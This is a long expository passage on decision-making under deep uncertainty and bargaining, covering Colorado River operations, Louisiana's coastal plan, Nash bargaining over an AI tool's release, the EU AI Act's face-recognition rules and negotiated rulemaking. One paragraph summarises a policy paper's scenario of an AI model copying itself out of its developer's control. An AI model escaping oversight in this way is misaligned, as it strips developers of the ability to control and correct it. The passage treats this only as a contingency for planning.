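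The percentages are easier to misread. They depend on which sequences were selected, and the program looked for unusual ones after the Bureau had removed 996 very wet sequences from one source. The Bureau's technical appendix therefore uses the percentages to rank the options, not as chances of success. But the public summary says that the higher the percentage, the "more likely" Lake Powell is to stay high enough to generate power. Wording like this can pass on to the public the hidden probabilities that critics of robustness methods complain about.

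### Better options and a clearer trade-off

The analysis also helped people design options. In 2023, the Bureau gave six training webinars for states, tribes, cities, irrigation districts, campaign groups and Mexico. It also opened a website where anyone could invent operating rules, set their own performance measures and see when the rules failed. By November 2025, the site had 791 registered users, who had created 356 strategies. The site played a major part in shaping Maximum Operational Flexibility, which began as a proposal from conservation groups. Federal agencies also used it to set the goals for Lake Powell in Enhanced Coordination, which drew on ideas from a group of tribes. These two options protected Lake Powell best. In a comment on the draft, published by Audubon (2026), a coalition of conservation groups praised the use of deep-uncertainty methods as "an important step forward".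 This is weak evidence of wider approval, since conservation groups had supplied the top-scoring option.

Both of the strongest options for Lake Powell in the table allow cuts of at least 3 million acre-feet a year, compared with the 7.5 million that the three Lower Basin states are entitled to in a normal year. They also release less water from Lake Powell in dry years, which protects that reservoir but leaves less for users downstream. Even so, if the river averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year, Lake Mead would be below 975 feet in more than half of all months under both options.

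Supply Driven, which came out of discussions with the states, did little better than No Action at Lake Powell. Basic Coordination, which the Bureau designed to need no new agreements, did hardly any better. The analysis could therefore show that the options the states were most likely to accept were poor, but not which states should accept a larger loss.

### Failed talks and a federal decision

In 2023 the federal government and the states set out to write detailed rules for the next 20 years. Snider (2026) reports in *The West's moment of reckoning is here on the Colorado River* that the talks coincided with one of the driest periods on record, after the states had used most of the stored water that might have made a compromise easier. The Bureau left a preferred option out of its draft in January 2026 to give the states more time. The Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, convened all seven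 governors several times, which the department says no secretary had done in modern history. That winter's snowpack was the lowest since records began in the 1930s. In June the Bureau announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if the states did not agree (Myskow, 2026, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*).

The states did not agree, and the department issued its decision on August 21, 2026. It had to act because someone has to decide each month how much water to release through the dams. The decision is mostly a framework for later decisions. It caps cuts to the Lower Basin states' water at 3 million acre-feet a year until 2036 and leaves the actual amounts to guidelines that the department expects to issue every two years. If the states reach an agreement in the meantime, the department will give it priority.

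The framework was not among the options in the draft. The department developed it in the spring of 2026 and could test it only by making assumptions about the guidelines it might later issue. The ceiling matches the largest cut in Enhanced Coordination, so the framework allows the severe cuts that the analysis favoured in dry futures. Whether those cuts are made depends on later secretaries and the courts.

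The first guidelines, the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), cut the Lower Basin's use by 1.25 million acre-feet in both 2027 and 2028.

| State | Normal share (acre-feet) | Cut (acre-feet) | Cut as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 760,000 | 27% |
| California | 4,400,000 | 440,000 | 10% |
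| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 | 17% |

The total comes from the Lower Basin states' own proposal, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026). If those states don't sign the agreements needed to carry out this split, the secretary divides the same total according to existing law. The department can also reduce the yearly release from Lake Powell to 6 million acre-feet, or to 5 million after consulting the states, and send down extra water from upstream reservoirs.

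These cuts may require little further reduction in water use. Schmidt, Castle and colleagues (2026) found in *The Colorado River Water Supply Crisis in a Few Graphs* that Lower Basin users had already reduced their consumption over the past four years by about as much as the initial targets in the final review. The federal government had paid for some of those savings. The department could therefore impose the first two years' cuts without settling who will lose water if the drought gets worse, and Snider calls the plan "effectively a kick-the-can exercise".

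### The lawsuits

Nevada sued three days after the decision. It could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet, according to *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation* (Heath, 2026). The guidelines take only 50,000 acre-feet from Nevada in the first two years, so the larger figure seems to describe what the framework could permit later. The department says it has not adopted any of the divisions it modelled for deeper cuts. But Nevada relies on the river to supply Las Vegas, and the possibility of a 71% cut may be reason enough to sue.

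The plaintiffs want the court to strike down the framework, the guidelines and the final environmental review. They allege that the department misapplied the laws and agreements governing the river, misjudged environmental effects, and did not consider a reasonable range of alternatives, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*. The department had tested six options across 1,200 futures, but this did not prevent the complaint about alternatives.

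Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, at first sounded satisfied, saying the state had escaped "disastrous and unacceptable forced federal water cuts", Eos reported. The Gila River Indian Community in Arizona criticised the decision. But by December, Arizona had joined Nevada's suit, and the agency that brings Colorado River water to central Arizona was asking the court to let it join too. *Everyone loses if the Colorado River compact heads to Supreme Court* (Thakore, 2026) cites experts who fear that litigation will be costly and settle little.

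The Colorado River Research Group is an independent group of academics and former water officials. In its report *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), the group's chair, Doug Kenney, writes that the system for adapting the river's management to changing conditions "has collapsed" and that judges are taking over from negotiators. According to the report, the river's flow has averaged 10.3 million acre-feet over the past seven years, 32% below the twentieth-century average. Kenney still sees ways forward through reforms to the basin's governance and different uses of its dams.

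Blaming the analysis for the collapse would be unfair. It gave people a common model and common measures, and it exposed weaknesses in the states' preferred ideas. But it mainly showed that the basin needed to use much less water, which made it more urgent to decide who would cut back. Better information about the size of a loss can therefore intensify a dispute over who bears it.

### Louisiana's coast

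Louisiana had more success in turning robustness analysis into law. The state has lost about 1,900 square miles of coastal land since the 1930s, and after hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005 its legislature set up a coastal authority to write and regularly update a master plan. For the 2012 edition, RAND built a planning tool. Computer models estimated how each of nearly 400 possible projects, including levees, new marshes and raised houses, would affect land and flood damage over 50 years. They repeated the estimates under different assumptions about factors such as sea-level rise and sinking land.

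The tool then searched for the set of projects that would build the most land and prevent the most damage, given a budget of about $50 billion and the available supply of river water and sediment. Planners varied the goals, for example by giving more weight to land in 20 years than in 50, and checked the results against other concerns, including fishing communities and shipping. They chose 109 projects, and the legislature approved the plan unanimously in 2012.

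One of the largest projects was the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, a gated channel through the Mississippi's levee south of New Orleans. It would have carried river water and sediment into a shallow basin to rebuild marsh. The US Army Corps of Engineers estimated in 2022 that after 50 years the basin would have about 21 square miles more land with the project than without it. The Corps also expected the fresh water to seriously harm oysters, brown shrimp and dolphins. The state promised money to help fishing communities adapt. Construction began in 2023, paid for largely from the settlement over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

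Fishing groups and the local parish fought the project. Jeff Landry, who became governor in 2024, argued that it would ruin the area's fisheries and way of life. The Corps suspended the project's permit in April 2025, and the state cancelled the project that July after spending more than $500 million. Officials cited the harm to fisheries, but also the suspended permit, the lawsuits and a total cost that had passed $3 billion, so it is hard to say whether the harm to fisheries alone would have stopped it.

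The planners knew from the start that diversions would hurt some fisheries, so poor forecasting does not explain the cancellation. In 2012 legislators voted on a list of projects that offered something to most of the coast, and the losses from any one project were years away. By 2025 the people who stood to lose were particular shrimpers and oyster growers with lawyers and a sympathetic governor. The tool added up land across the whole coast, but an extra square mile of marsh does not make up for an oyster grower's dead beds. Britain's radioactive waste committee similarly won broad support for a disposal method before anyone had to choose a site. Louisiana's plan has outlasted its best-known project, and the legislature approved new editions in 2017 and 2023.

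### Use in real decisions and effects on users

Far more researchers than officials have used these methods. The Bureau, which has an interest in presenting them as established, describes them as widely accepted in academic research but reports only "several" applications elsewhere. It cites two, one of them a 2007 RAND study of terrorism insurance. Its own 2012 study informed planning without setting any rules, and it describes the 2026 review as the first in the basin to use the methods for an actual decision covering many subjects. Even in that review, the department chose a framework it devised after the main comparison. Because a method can be part of a decision without determining it, its influence is hard to measure.

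Controlled evidence about users is scarce too. In an experiment published in 2017, Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues had people use a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Some saw how each strategy performed in a range of scenarios, and others saw forecasts. Both groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but those who saw scenarios more often chose one that did well across the whole range, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. This supports the claim that how uncertainty is presented affects what people choose. But the participants had no livelihoods at stake and no opponents, so the experiment is weak evidence about a dispute like Nevada's. Lempert also helped develop the method, so independent replications would be welcome.

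### Applying the method to AI

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the safety policies of companies developing the most powerful AI models concentrate on preventing harm and largely neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha recommends robust decision making instead, and lists scenarios that current policies miss because they cross the usual categories. In one, a cyberattack disables a biology laboratory's safety controls. In another, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself, and nobody knows how dangerous it is.

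The practical proposal is a scenario response registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by a rotating independent panel. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts among the plans. Organisations with good plans might receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and any organisation could forfeit a bond if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

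The attraction for deadlocked parties is that they can say how they would respond to a disaster without first agreeing on how likely it is. In the flaw-finder example, the developer might promise to stop publishing repairs for a week if more than 20 clinics suffered break-ins in a month. The clinics might file a plan to disconnect their old systems, which takes ten days. Anyone comparing the plans would see that the pause was three days too short, and the parties could fix that before an attack. The registry would not settle whether 20 break-ins is too many.

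Mengesha expects resistance, since companies like to keep their options open when they negotiate with regulators and competitors. Poorly set triggers would also damage credibility when they raise false alarms and let harm build up when they miss real problems. A clear, conditional plan need not be cautious, either. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without them. This is the kind of explicit rule a registry would collect, but it weakens protection.

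The registry borrows the idea of acting on agreed signals, but leaves out the simulation modelling that robust decision making relied on most on the Colorado. The Bureau had more than a century of flow records and a simulation of the river that the parties had used for years. No comparable model links the release of an AI system to its effects on society. Ziosi and colleagues find that even established techniques for analysing hazards have been applied comparatively little to frontier AI, which lacks a stable scientific consensus. Whether robust decision making suits frontier AI is therefore largely untested, and Mengesha argues for trying it but reports no trial. A regulator could start with narrower questions that records can help answer, such as how quickly clinics install repairs and how quickly attackers exploit the flaws those repairs reveal.

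## Bargaining over release terms

After the Colorado River modelling, the states still had to settle who would go without water, and bargaining addresses that kind of question directly. The procedures described so far mostly treat each party's losses as fixed. In a bargain, the parties can change those losses by offering one another money, services or concessions on other matters in return for consent.

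A party's disagreement point is what it gets if talks fail. Bargainers compare each offer with that outcome rather than with a separate standard of what is acceptable. The zone of agreement is the range of deals that leave every party at least as well off as its disagreement point.

### A price for vetted release

Suppose the law requires prior approval, so the flaw-finder is withheld if the parties cannot agree. Vetted release would gain the developer 50 points and the regulator 20, but the clinics and town councils would refuse it because they would lose 35.

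The developer now offers a service package in which its engineers install repairs on the clinics' old systems and watch them for break-ins. Suppose a package that reduces the developer's gain by x points also reduces the clinics' loss by x points. The developer then gains 50 − x from the deal and the clinics gain x − 35, so both benefit when x is between 35 and 50.

Within that range the developer wants 35 and the clinics want 50. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points. Here the product is (50 − x) × (x − 35) × 20. The regulator gains 20 from every package, so its gain doesn't affect the choice. At x = 37, the developer gains 13 and the clinics gain 2, and the product of those two gains is 26. That product peaks at 56.25 when x is 42.5, where the developer and the clinics each gain 7.5.

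The regulator does well here without contributing anything. If it could pay for some of the engineers on the same terms, each party would gain about 11.7 under the Nash solution, with the developer contributing 38.3 and the regulator 8.3.

### Why multiply the gains

Nash did not simply pick the product because it looked fair. He showed that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, list as follows:

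- Pareto efficiency: no other available deal makes one party better off without making another worse off.
- Symmetry: parties in interchangeable positions gain equally.
- Scale invariance: the deal stays the same if one party changes the unit or the zero point of its scores.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the deal stays the same if the parties strike out other deals that they had not chosen.

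The proof assumes that the parties can also mix deals, by shares or by lottery.

Scale invariance avoids the problem with adding up the losses. Suppose the clinics multiply their row by 3. Vetted release is now a loss of 105 points for them, but each hour of an engineer's work is also worth three times as many points, so their gain from the package is 3 × (x − 35). This triples the product for every x, so the peak stays at 42.5. If the parties added their gains instead, they would be indifferent among the packages before the change but favour the largest after it.

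A party can still profit from a selective lie, as it can at an approval gate. If the clinics claimed that vetted release cost them 45 when it really cost 35, the solution would move to 47.5 and their true gain would rise from 7.5 to 12.5.

The fourth axiom is more open to dispute. It protects the result from the menu dependence of minimax regret, because nobody can shift the deal by adding or removing an option that loses. Suppose, though, that the developer has only enough engineers for packages up to 44. The Nash solution stays at 42.5, since that package is still available. In 1975 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that makes each party's gain proportional to the most it could have gained. Before the limit, each side could have gained up to 15, and the two rules agreed. With the limit, the clinics can gain at most 9, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky package falls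 to about 40.6. Neither answer is a mistake, and parties who plan to use a formula should choose it before they know which one favours them.

There is some reason to expect people to reach the Nash solution even if they have never heard of it. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth slightly less to both. If they are equally impatient, the deal they reach approaches the Nash solution as the loss from each round of delay shrinks towards zero. But Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar note that real negotiators anchor on opening offers and often settle early, well short of the best deal available to them.

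### When release is the default

Now suppose that no law requires permission, so failed talks lead to full release. Vetted release is again the option that gives the parties a joint gain to share, but this time the developer loses by it.

| | Default: withholding | Default: full release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain from vetted release, before any payment | 50 | −35 |
| Security regulator's gain | 20 | 50 |
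| Clinics' and councils' gain | −35 | 50 |
| Payment under the Nash solution | Developer gives the clinics 42.5 | Clinics give the developer 42.5 |
| Developer's final loss | 82.5 | −2.5 |
| Regulator's final loss | 20 | 20 |
| Clinics' and councils' final loss | 2.5 | 87.5 |

The developer's −2.5 means that the payment more than covers its loss. The same model goes to the same customers in both columns, but the clinics end up 85 points worse off in the second. The economist Ronald Coase made the general point in 1960 that when bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them the law favours, but the law determines who pays. In the United States, where the state laws on frontier models leave release as the default, the clinics would bargain from the position shown in the right-hand column.

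Coase's condition is hard to meet, and the clinics may have nothing worth 42.5 points to give. In that case the regulator could compensate the developer, because vetted release saves the regulator 50 points and the developer needs only 35 to agree. If nobody has the money, full release goes ahead even though a better deal is possible in theory. Many people would also object to paying a company not to expose them to criminals. The Nash solution doesn't address that objection, because it takes the disagreement point as given, whether or not it is fair.

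### Services, trades and contingent terms

A side payment works only if it is worth enough to the receiver relative to what the giver loses by providing it. If the developer's engineers were slow and the developer lost 1.5 points for each point of relief it provided, it would lose 52.5 points on the smallest package the clinics would accept, more than it gains. Cash avoids that waste, but a clinic with no security staff may struggle to turn it into protection.

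Parties can often do better by trading across issues, with each giving way on what it cares about less. Suppose the clinics agree to vetted release on two conditions. First, the developer must delay publication, which lowers its score by 10 points and raises the clinics' by 17. Second, the developer must accept liability for break-ins that exploit its published repairs. It loses only 12 points from liability because it can insure itself cheaply, while the clinics gain 25 because one uninsured break-in could close them. The developer gives up 22 points in total and the clinics gain 42, so the clinics finish 7 points ahead of the default and the developer 28. If the two sides had negotiated each issue separately, they would have had nothing to trade.

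Parties whose forecasts differ can agree on a contingent term, a promise that takes effect only if a stated event happens. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a wave of break-ins at 10%, the clinics put it at 60%, and the clinics expect to lose 35 points overall from vetted release. The developer promises compensation worth 65 points if the wave comes. The developer expects to give up 6.5 points on this promise, and the clinics expect to receive 39, which is more than their expected loss, so both expect to gain. If both forecast 30%, the developer would expect to give up 19.5 points and the clinics to receive 19.5, no better than a fixed package. Contingent terms therefore help when parties disagree about facts but do little when they disagree about values.

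They also share a weakness with the laboratory test that both parties wanted for opposite reasons, since one side will turn out to be wrong. If the wave comes, the developer loses 40 + 65 = 105, which is worse than if it had never released the model, and it will look for a way out. The clinics would be wise to ask in advance for a bond and for a trigger that an outsider can check, such as a count of reported break-ins. The developer would want the terms to require the clinics to keep up their own defences.

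### Police face recognition in the AI Act

The negotiators of the European Union's AI Act bargained over several issues at once, and one of them was close to a pure value disagreement. It concerned police use of real-time remote biometric identification, in which software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted people. The European Commission's original proposal banned police from using it in public places, with exceptions. The European Parliament removed the exceptions in June 2023, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The Parliament also wanted to forbid most identification from recordings after the event, according to *AI Act*, by the law firm CMS. Several member states, negotiating through the Council, which represents national governments, wanted more freedom for their police.

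*EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023), from the American privacy organisation EPIC, reports that the last month of talks had stalled on two major issues. One was the exceptions for police and national security, and the other was foundation models. The Parliament wanted binding rules for these models, while France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct.

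The final talks took more than 37 hours in December 2023. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that negotiators dealt with foundation models in an opening 22-hour session, and that the Parliament's approach seemed to prevail. Models that pose systemic risks would face mandatory evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting, supplemented by codes of practice. The negotiators then spent a day on prohibited uses and security, where the Council seemed to have the stronger position. It got its exceptions for real-time identification, an exemption for military uses, and an emergency procedure that lets police deploy some high-risk tools before the usual checks. The Parliament kept bans on scraping faces from the internet to build databases and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

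This looks like a trade across issues, with each institution winning where it cared most, though two separate sessions could have produced the same pattern without anyone offering a swap. The default, which was having no Act, explains part of the pattern. There would have been no AI-specific ban on police use, so a breakdown in talks would have hurt the Parliament more than the governments on that issue. But there would also have been no binding rules on foundation models, and the Parliament did well on those. The default gives a party leverage but doesn't guarantee the result. The governments also disagreed among themselves about how much they wanted a law.

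The compromise keeps the ban as the general rule. Magenta (2026), in *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*, gives the three purposes for which police have been able to use real-time identification since the ban took effect on February 2, 2025:

- searching for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking;
- preventing an imminent terrorist threat;
- identifying the perpetrators of certain very serious crimes, such as murder and terrorism.

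Police need prior permission from a court or an independent authority, except in justified emergencies. Critics thought the exceptions were too broad. Biometric Update quoted Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, calling it only an "in-principle prohibition". Both sides could still call the text a success, because it included a ban but allowed the uses governments most wanted.

By 2026 the argument had moved from the principle to its boundaries. Italy's government drafted a decree to bring national law into line with the Act. The draft permitted real-time identification under the Act's exceptions, but also let police collect biometric data from people passing through squares, stadiums and public events and keep it for seven days in case someone committed a crime there. The government argued that collecting data and recognising people were separate stages, and that only the second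 was biometric identification. Italy's data protection authority found the definition of these places too broad. Brando Benifei, who had negotiated the Act for the Parliament, said the decree risked mass collection. In late July a Commission spokesperson reminded Italy of the "clear prohibition" on using AI to follow people's daily movements.

Italy's cabinet approved an amended decree on facial recognition on August 4. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) reports that real-time use is lawful for only two purposes, preventing serious and specific threats and finding missing people or victims. Police may compare faces only with a database built for that operation, and must delete it when the authorisation expires. In urgent cases they can start without authorisation if they apply to the prosecutor within 24 hours, and the prosecutor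 then has another 24 hours to decide. The prosecutor's role is disputed because a neutral judge usually grants such permissions elsewhere in Italian criminal procedure. The government responded by involving a judge in the checks as well, according to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026), which also reports a ban on permanent biometric archives.

Italy had switched on real-time recognition by October 1, McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*. The day before, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) had reported that police in a growing number of member states were using or considering the technique. As a procedure, the bargain ended a deadlock and its text has held, but the negotiators reached it partly by agreeing on wording that each government would later apply for itself. The Commission, the data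 authority and the Italian opposition could at least argue from a shared rule, and the cabinet narrowed the decree before approving it.

### Holdouts, weak parties and absent ones

The worked example treats the clinics and councils as one party. Suppose there are 20 of them, each with a veto and each needing 1.75 points to break even. Once 19 have signed for that amount, the developer has given up 33.25 points and would still gain from giving up anything less than another 16.75. The last clinic can therefore demand almost ten times what the others got. Every clinic has a reason to sign last, so the deal may fail even though all 20 would gain from it. The usual remedies are for the clinics to negotiate as a group, or for the developer to promise that any improvement for one goes to all. Governments seeking sites to bury waste and agencies negotiating rules with industry have had to find their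 own remedies for this problem.

Splitting up the clinics changes the Nash solution too. When each of the 20 clinics' gains enters the product separately, the solution gives the developer and each clinic about 0.7 points. The package rises from 42.5 to about 49.3, although nobody's losses have changed. Scale invariance prevents a party from gaining by inflating the numbers it reports, but a group can still gain by bargaining as 20 separate parties.

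Bargaining also favors the side that loses less if talks fail. If a rival company releases a similar tool, the clinics' loss under withholding might rise from 10 to 30 while the other scores stay the same. Vetted release would then leave them only 15 points worse off than withholding, and the Nash package would shrink to 32.5. The developer would owe the clinics less because another company had already harmed them. Bargaining favors the more patient side too. With full release as the default, the clinics suffer break-ins while they negotiate. In Rubinstein's model, if delay reduces the value of a deal twice as fast for the clinics as for the developer, they get a third of the 15 points available, and the payment they make to the developer rises from 42.5 to 45.

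A developer might also threaten to make the fallback worse. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems approximate fair agreements among the people they affect. They count an agreement as binding only if it is free from deception, manipulation and coercion. That condition is sensible, but the worst imbalances in bargaining power don't require a threat. For example, twenty clinics short of money are in a weak bargaining position even if nobody threatens them.

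Some of the people who bear the losses do not take part in the bargaining. The trade described earlier keeps each flaw secret until the clinics have installed the repair, so a household running the same old software continues to use it without knowing about the flaw. The people whose faces Italian cameras scan took part in the AI Act talks only through their representatives. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complained in *EU AI Act* (2023) that the Act did not put "people and their rights front and center".

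Levine and colleagues suggest including absent people by simulating the bargain they would strike, using a model of each party's interests. They also list substitutes that take less effort, such as applying the terms of earlier agreements. But they think actual bargaining is particularly important in new situations with many parties, where people need a definite agreement. A frontier release usually fits that description. Simulating a clinic might help a developer notice a harm it had overlooked, but it would not give the developer the real clinic's consent.

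### Harms that people refuse to price

All of these calculations assume that some payment could make up for the loss. Psychologists call commitments that people refuse to trade for material benefits sacred values. The best-known field evidence on them comes from *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007), a study of 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises on offer, but 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about four-fifths of the refugees held that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify giving way.

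The researchers randomly divided each sample into thirds. One third responded to a bare peace deal, another to the same deal with a material benefit added, and the last third to the deal with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each population considered two sets of deals, of which these are examples:

| People surveyed | Bare deal | Material addition | Symbolic addition |
|---|---|---|---|
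| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return, and there are two states | The United States and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
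| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem, and there are two states | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

As bargaining theory predicts, the material addition softened opposition among people who opposed the compromise but didn't treat the issue as sacred. Absolutists who saw the addition, however, reported more anger and disgust, and more support for violent opposition, than absolutists who saw the deal without it. Some of the additions promised a peaceful and prosperous life instead of money, so the reaction was not simply a dislike of cash.

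The symbolic concessions reduced extreme reactions. Among the students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by nearly half, as did the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among the settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by three-quarters. The concessions were meant to have no practical value. In the settlers' deal, for instance, Israel was already taking in no refugees, so the Palestinians' renunciation changed nothing in practice. The concessions also did not make people more confident that the deal would work. The respondents seem to have cared about the acknowledgement itself.

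These deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured anger and approval of violence rather than votes on a real treaty. People lose nothing by calling a value absolute in a survey, and some earlier laboratory work had suggested that they abandon such values if offered enough in return. *The price of your soul* describes a test with real money, in which participants could ask for up to $100 to sign a statement or refuse to sell. Most responses were either $1 bids or refusals, and most people refused to sell at least some of their answers, although signing committed them to nothing. This supports the idea that some refusals are sincere, at least for small sums.

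Leaders responded somewhat differently from the public. In February 2007, Atran, Axelrod and Davis put similar trades to leaders on the various sides (*Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, 2007). Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, refused a deal without a right of return, and refused more emphatically when it came with American aid for rebuilding: "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He told them an apology mattered, but only as a beginning, because people had lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, would consider a two-state deal if the Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state, but he also wanted changed textbooks and adjusted borders. For these leaders, a symbolic concession opened the bargaining over material terms but did not replace it. The paper also describes an older case in which the symbolic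 concession had to come first. Israel was in dire economic straits after 1948, but it insisted that Germany publicly declare its contrition for the murder of Europe's Jews before the two discussed money.

Findings about disputes over Jerusalem may not carry over to disputes over software, which are far less charged. Still, a clinic director who believes that patients have a right to confidential records could well take an early offer of cash as an insult, but might welcome engineers who prevent the break-ins. A developer could easily acknowledge in public that its release puts the clinics at risk before mentioning compensation. The acknowledgement will probably not help much if the developer does not intend to reduce the risk.

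Negotiators also need to tell a sacred value from a bargaining position, since a party that says "not at any price" may be holding out for a better offer. Ginges and colleagues identified absolutists by asking them, which works in a survey, where respondents gain nothing from their answer, but a party to a negotiation might gain a great deal by claiming to be one. One safer approach is to ask what the party would want changed about the release itself, which someone with a sincere objection can usually answer without naming a sum.

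## What negotiated rules and licences achieved

Since 1983, American agencies have invited likely opponents to negotiate the text of regulations on subjects from air pollution to student loans, and scholars have tallied the outcomes. Dam owners and their critics have negotiated licences in a similar way, and the United States and Canada have taken opposite approaches to finding a site for nuclear waste. These cases show how well negotiated agreements hold up after they take effect.

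### How a committee drafts a rule

An American agency normally makes a rule by "notice and comment". Its staff draft the rule, publish the draft, read the public's comments and issue a final version with reasons. Anyone the rule harms may then sue. Negotiated rulemaking adds a committee before the draft exists. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, set out the steps under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990:

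1. The head of the agency decides whether negotiation would serve the public interest. The Act asks whether the rule will significantly affect only a limited number of identifiable interests, whether their representatives would bargain in good faith, and whether they are reasonably likely to agree within a fixed time.
2. The agency publishes a notice listing those interests and the people it proposes to represent them. Anyone who feels left out has 30 days to apply for a seat. The committee normally has at most 25 members, at least one of them from the agency.
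3. The committee meets in public, often with a neutral mediator, and tries to reach consensus on a text. Consensus means that every member concurs, unless the members unanimously choose a looser definition.
4. If they succeed, the agency usually publishes their text as its own proposed rule, though the Act does not oblige it to. Notice and comment then go ahead as usual, and the courts give the final rule no extra deference.

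Each member can therefore block a consensus, but if the talks fail the agency writes the rule itself, so no member can block the rule. At an approval gate, by contrast, one refusal leaves the default outcome in place. In the worked table, a regulator with the agency's power could order vetted release, its own first choice, whatever the others said. The developer and the clinics would then have good reason to bargain over the terms of vetted release and little reason to hold out for their own first choices.

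The idea owes most to Philip Harter, a Washington lawyer who recommended it to a federal advisory body in 1982. Harter (1987), in *Negotiated Rulemaking*, recalled that he had expected nobody to take it seriously, but Congress did, partly because its members kept hearing that 80% of Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules ended up in court. Supporters promised faster rules and far fewer lawsuits. They also promised better information and rules that the affected parties would see as legitimate, though these benefits are harder to measure.

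### Did it save time or prevent lawsuits?

In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) checked the first two promises against the record. He found that federal agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings by the end of 1996. Of these, 35 had produced a final rule, 19 were pending and agencies had abandoned 13. Over the same years, the government issued more than 47,000 final rules.

He measured duration from the day an agency announced that it intended to form a committee to the day it published the final rule. The 35 rules took 835 days on average. The quickest, on drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days, and the slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took 2,528. He then compared the 12 negotiated rules finished by the EPA, the most of any agency, with a sample of the EPA's more substantial rules that two other researchers had timed. The negotiated rules averaged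 1,013 days and the sample averaged 1,108. But those researchers had counted from an earlier point, when a rule entered the EPA's internal tracking system. For four negotiated rules that both studies covered, that method added about four months, more than the three-month difference between the averages.

The claim that 80% of EPA rules were challenged in court came from speeches by a former head of the agency, with no analysis behind it. Coglianese checked court records and found much lower rates.

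| EPA rules | Number of rules | Share that someone challenged in court |
|---|---|---|
| All rules, 1987–1991 | 1,568 | 26% |
| Significant rules under the main air pollution and hazardous waste laws, 1980–1991 | 220 | 35% |
| Negotiated rules completed by the end of 1996 | 12 | 50% |

Twelve rules is a small sample. If negotiated rules had the same 35% chance of a lawsuit as the significant rules in the table, six or more of the twelve would end up in court about one time in five, so the figures don't show that negotiation provokes litigation. They are much harder to reconcile with the claim, in the Clinton administration's review of government, that negotiation had cut the rate to 20%. If that were the true rate, six or more challenges would happen only about one time in fifty.

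The lawsuits also show how a consensus breaks down. The best-known case is a rule on cleaner petrol, described in one report as a "nearly litigation-proof agreement". Within ten days of the final rule, the American Petroleum Institute, which had sat on the committee, sued because the EPA planned to publish data about individual refiners. A trade association of tanker-truck companies, which had no seat, sued because the rule made its members liable for the fuel they carried. Venezuela and Brazil, also absent, then won a ruling from the World Trade Organization that the rule discriminated against foreign refiners. In another case, furniture makers and environmental groups agreed to list certain chemicals as "of potential concern", although the furniture industry did not use them. The chemicals' manufacturers had no seat in the negotiations, and their trade associations sued.

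### Which rules and which lawsuits should count

According to Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, Harter replied that Coglianese had got start and end dates wrong and had treated an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. Measured properly, Harter said, negotiation cut the EPA's time by about 32%. He also said that whenever people challenged one of the rules in court, either the EPA had departed from the text the committee had agreed or the lawsuit concerned something else.

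The average time the EPA took to complete its negotiated rules depends on whether the farmworker rule is included. One party left those talks, the committee never reached full consensus, and the EPA finished the rule years later. Excluding it lowers the average from 1,013 days to about 876. The lower figure is right for estimating how long a successful negotiation takes. But an agency deciding whether to start a negotiation doesn't know whether it will succeed, so its estimate should include the failures.

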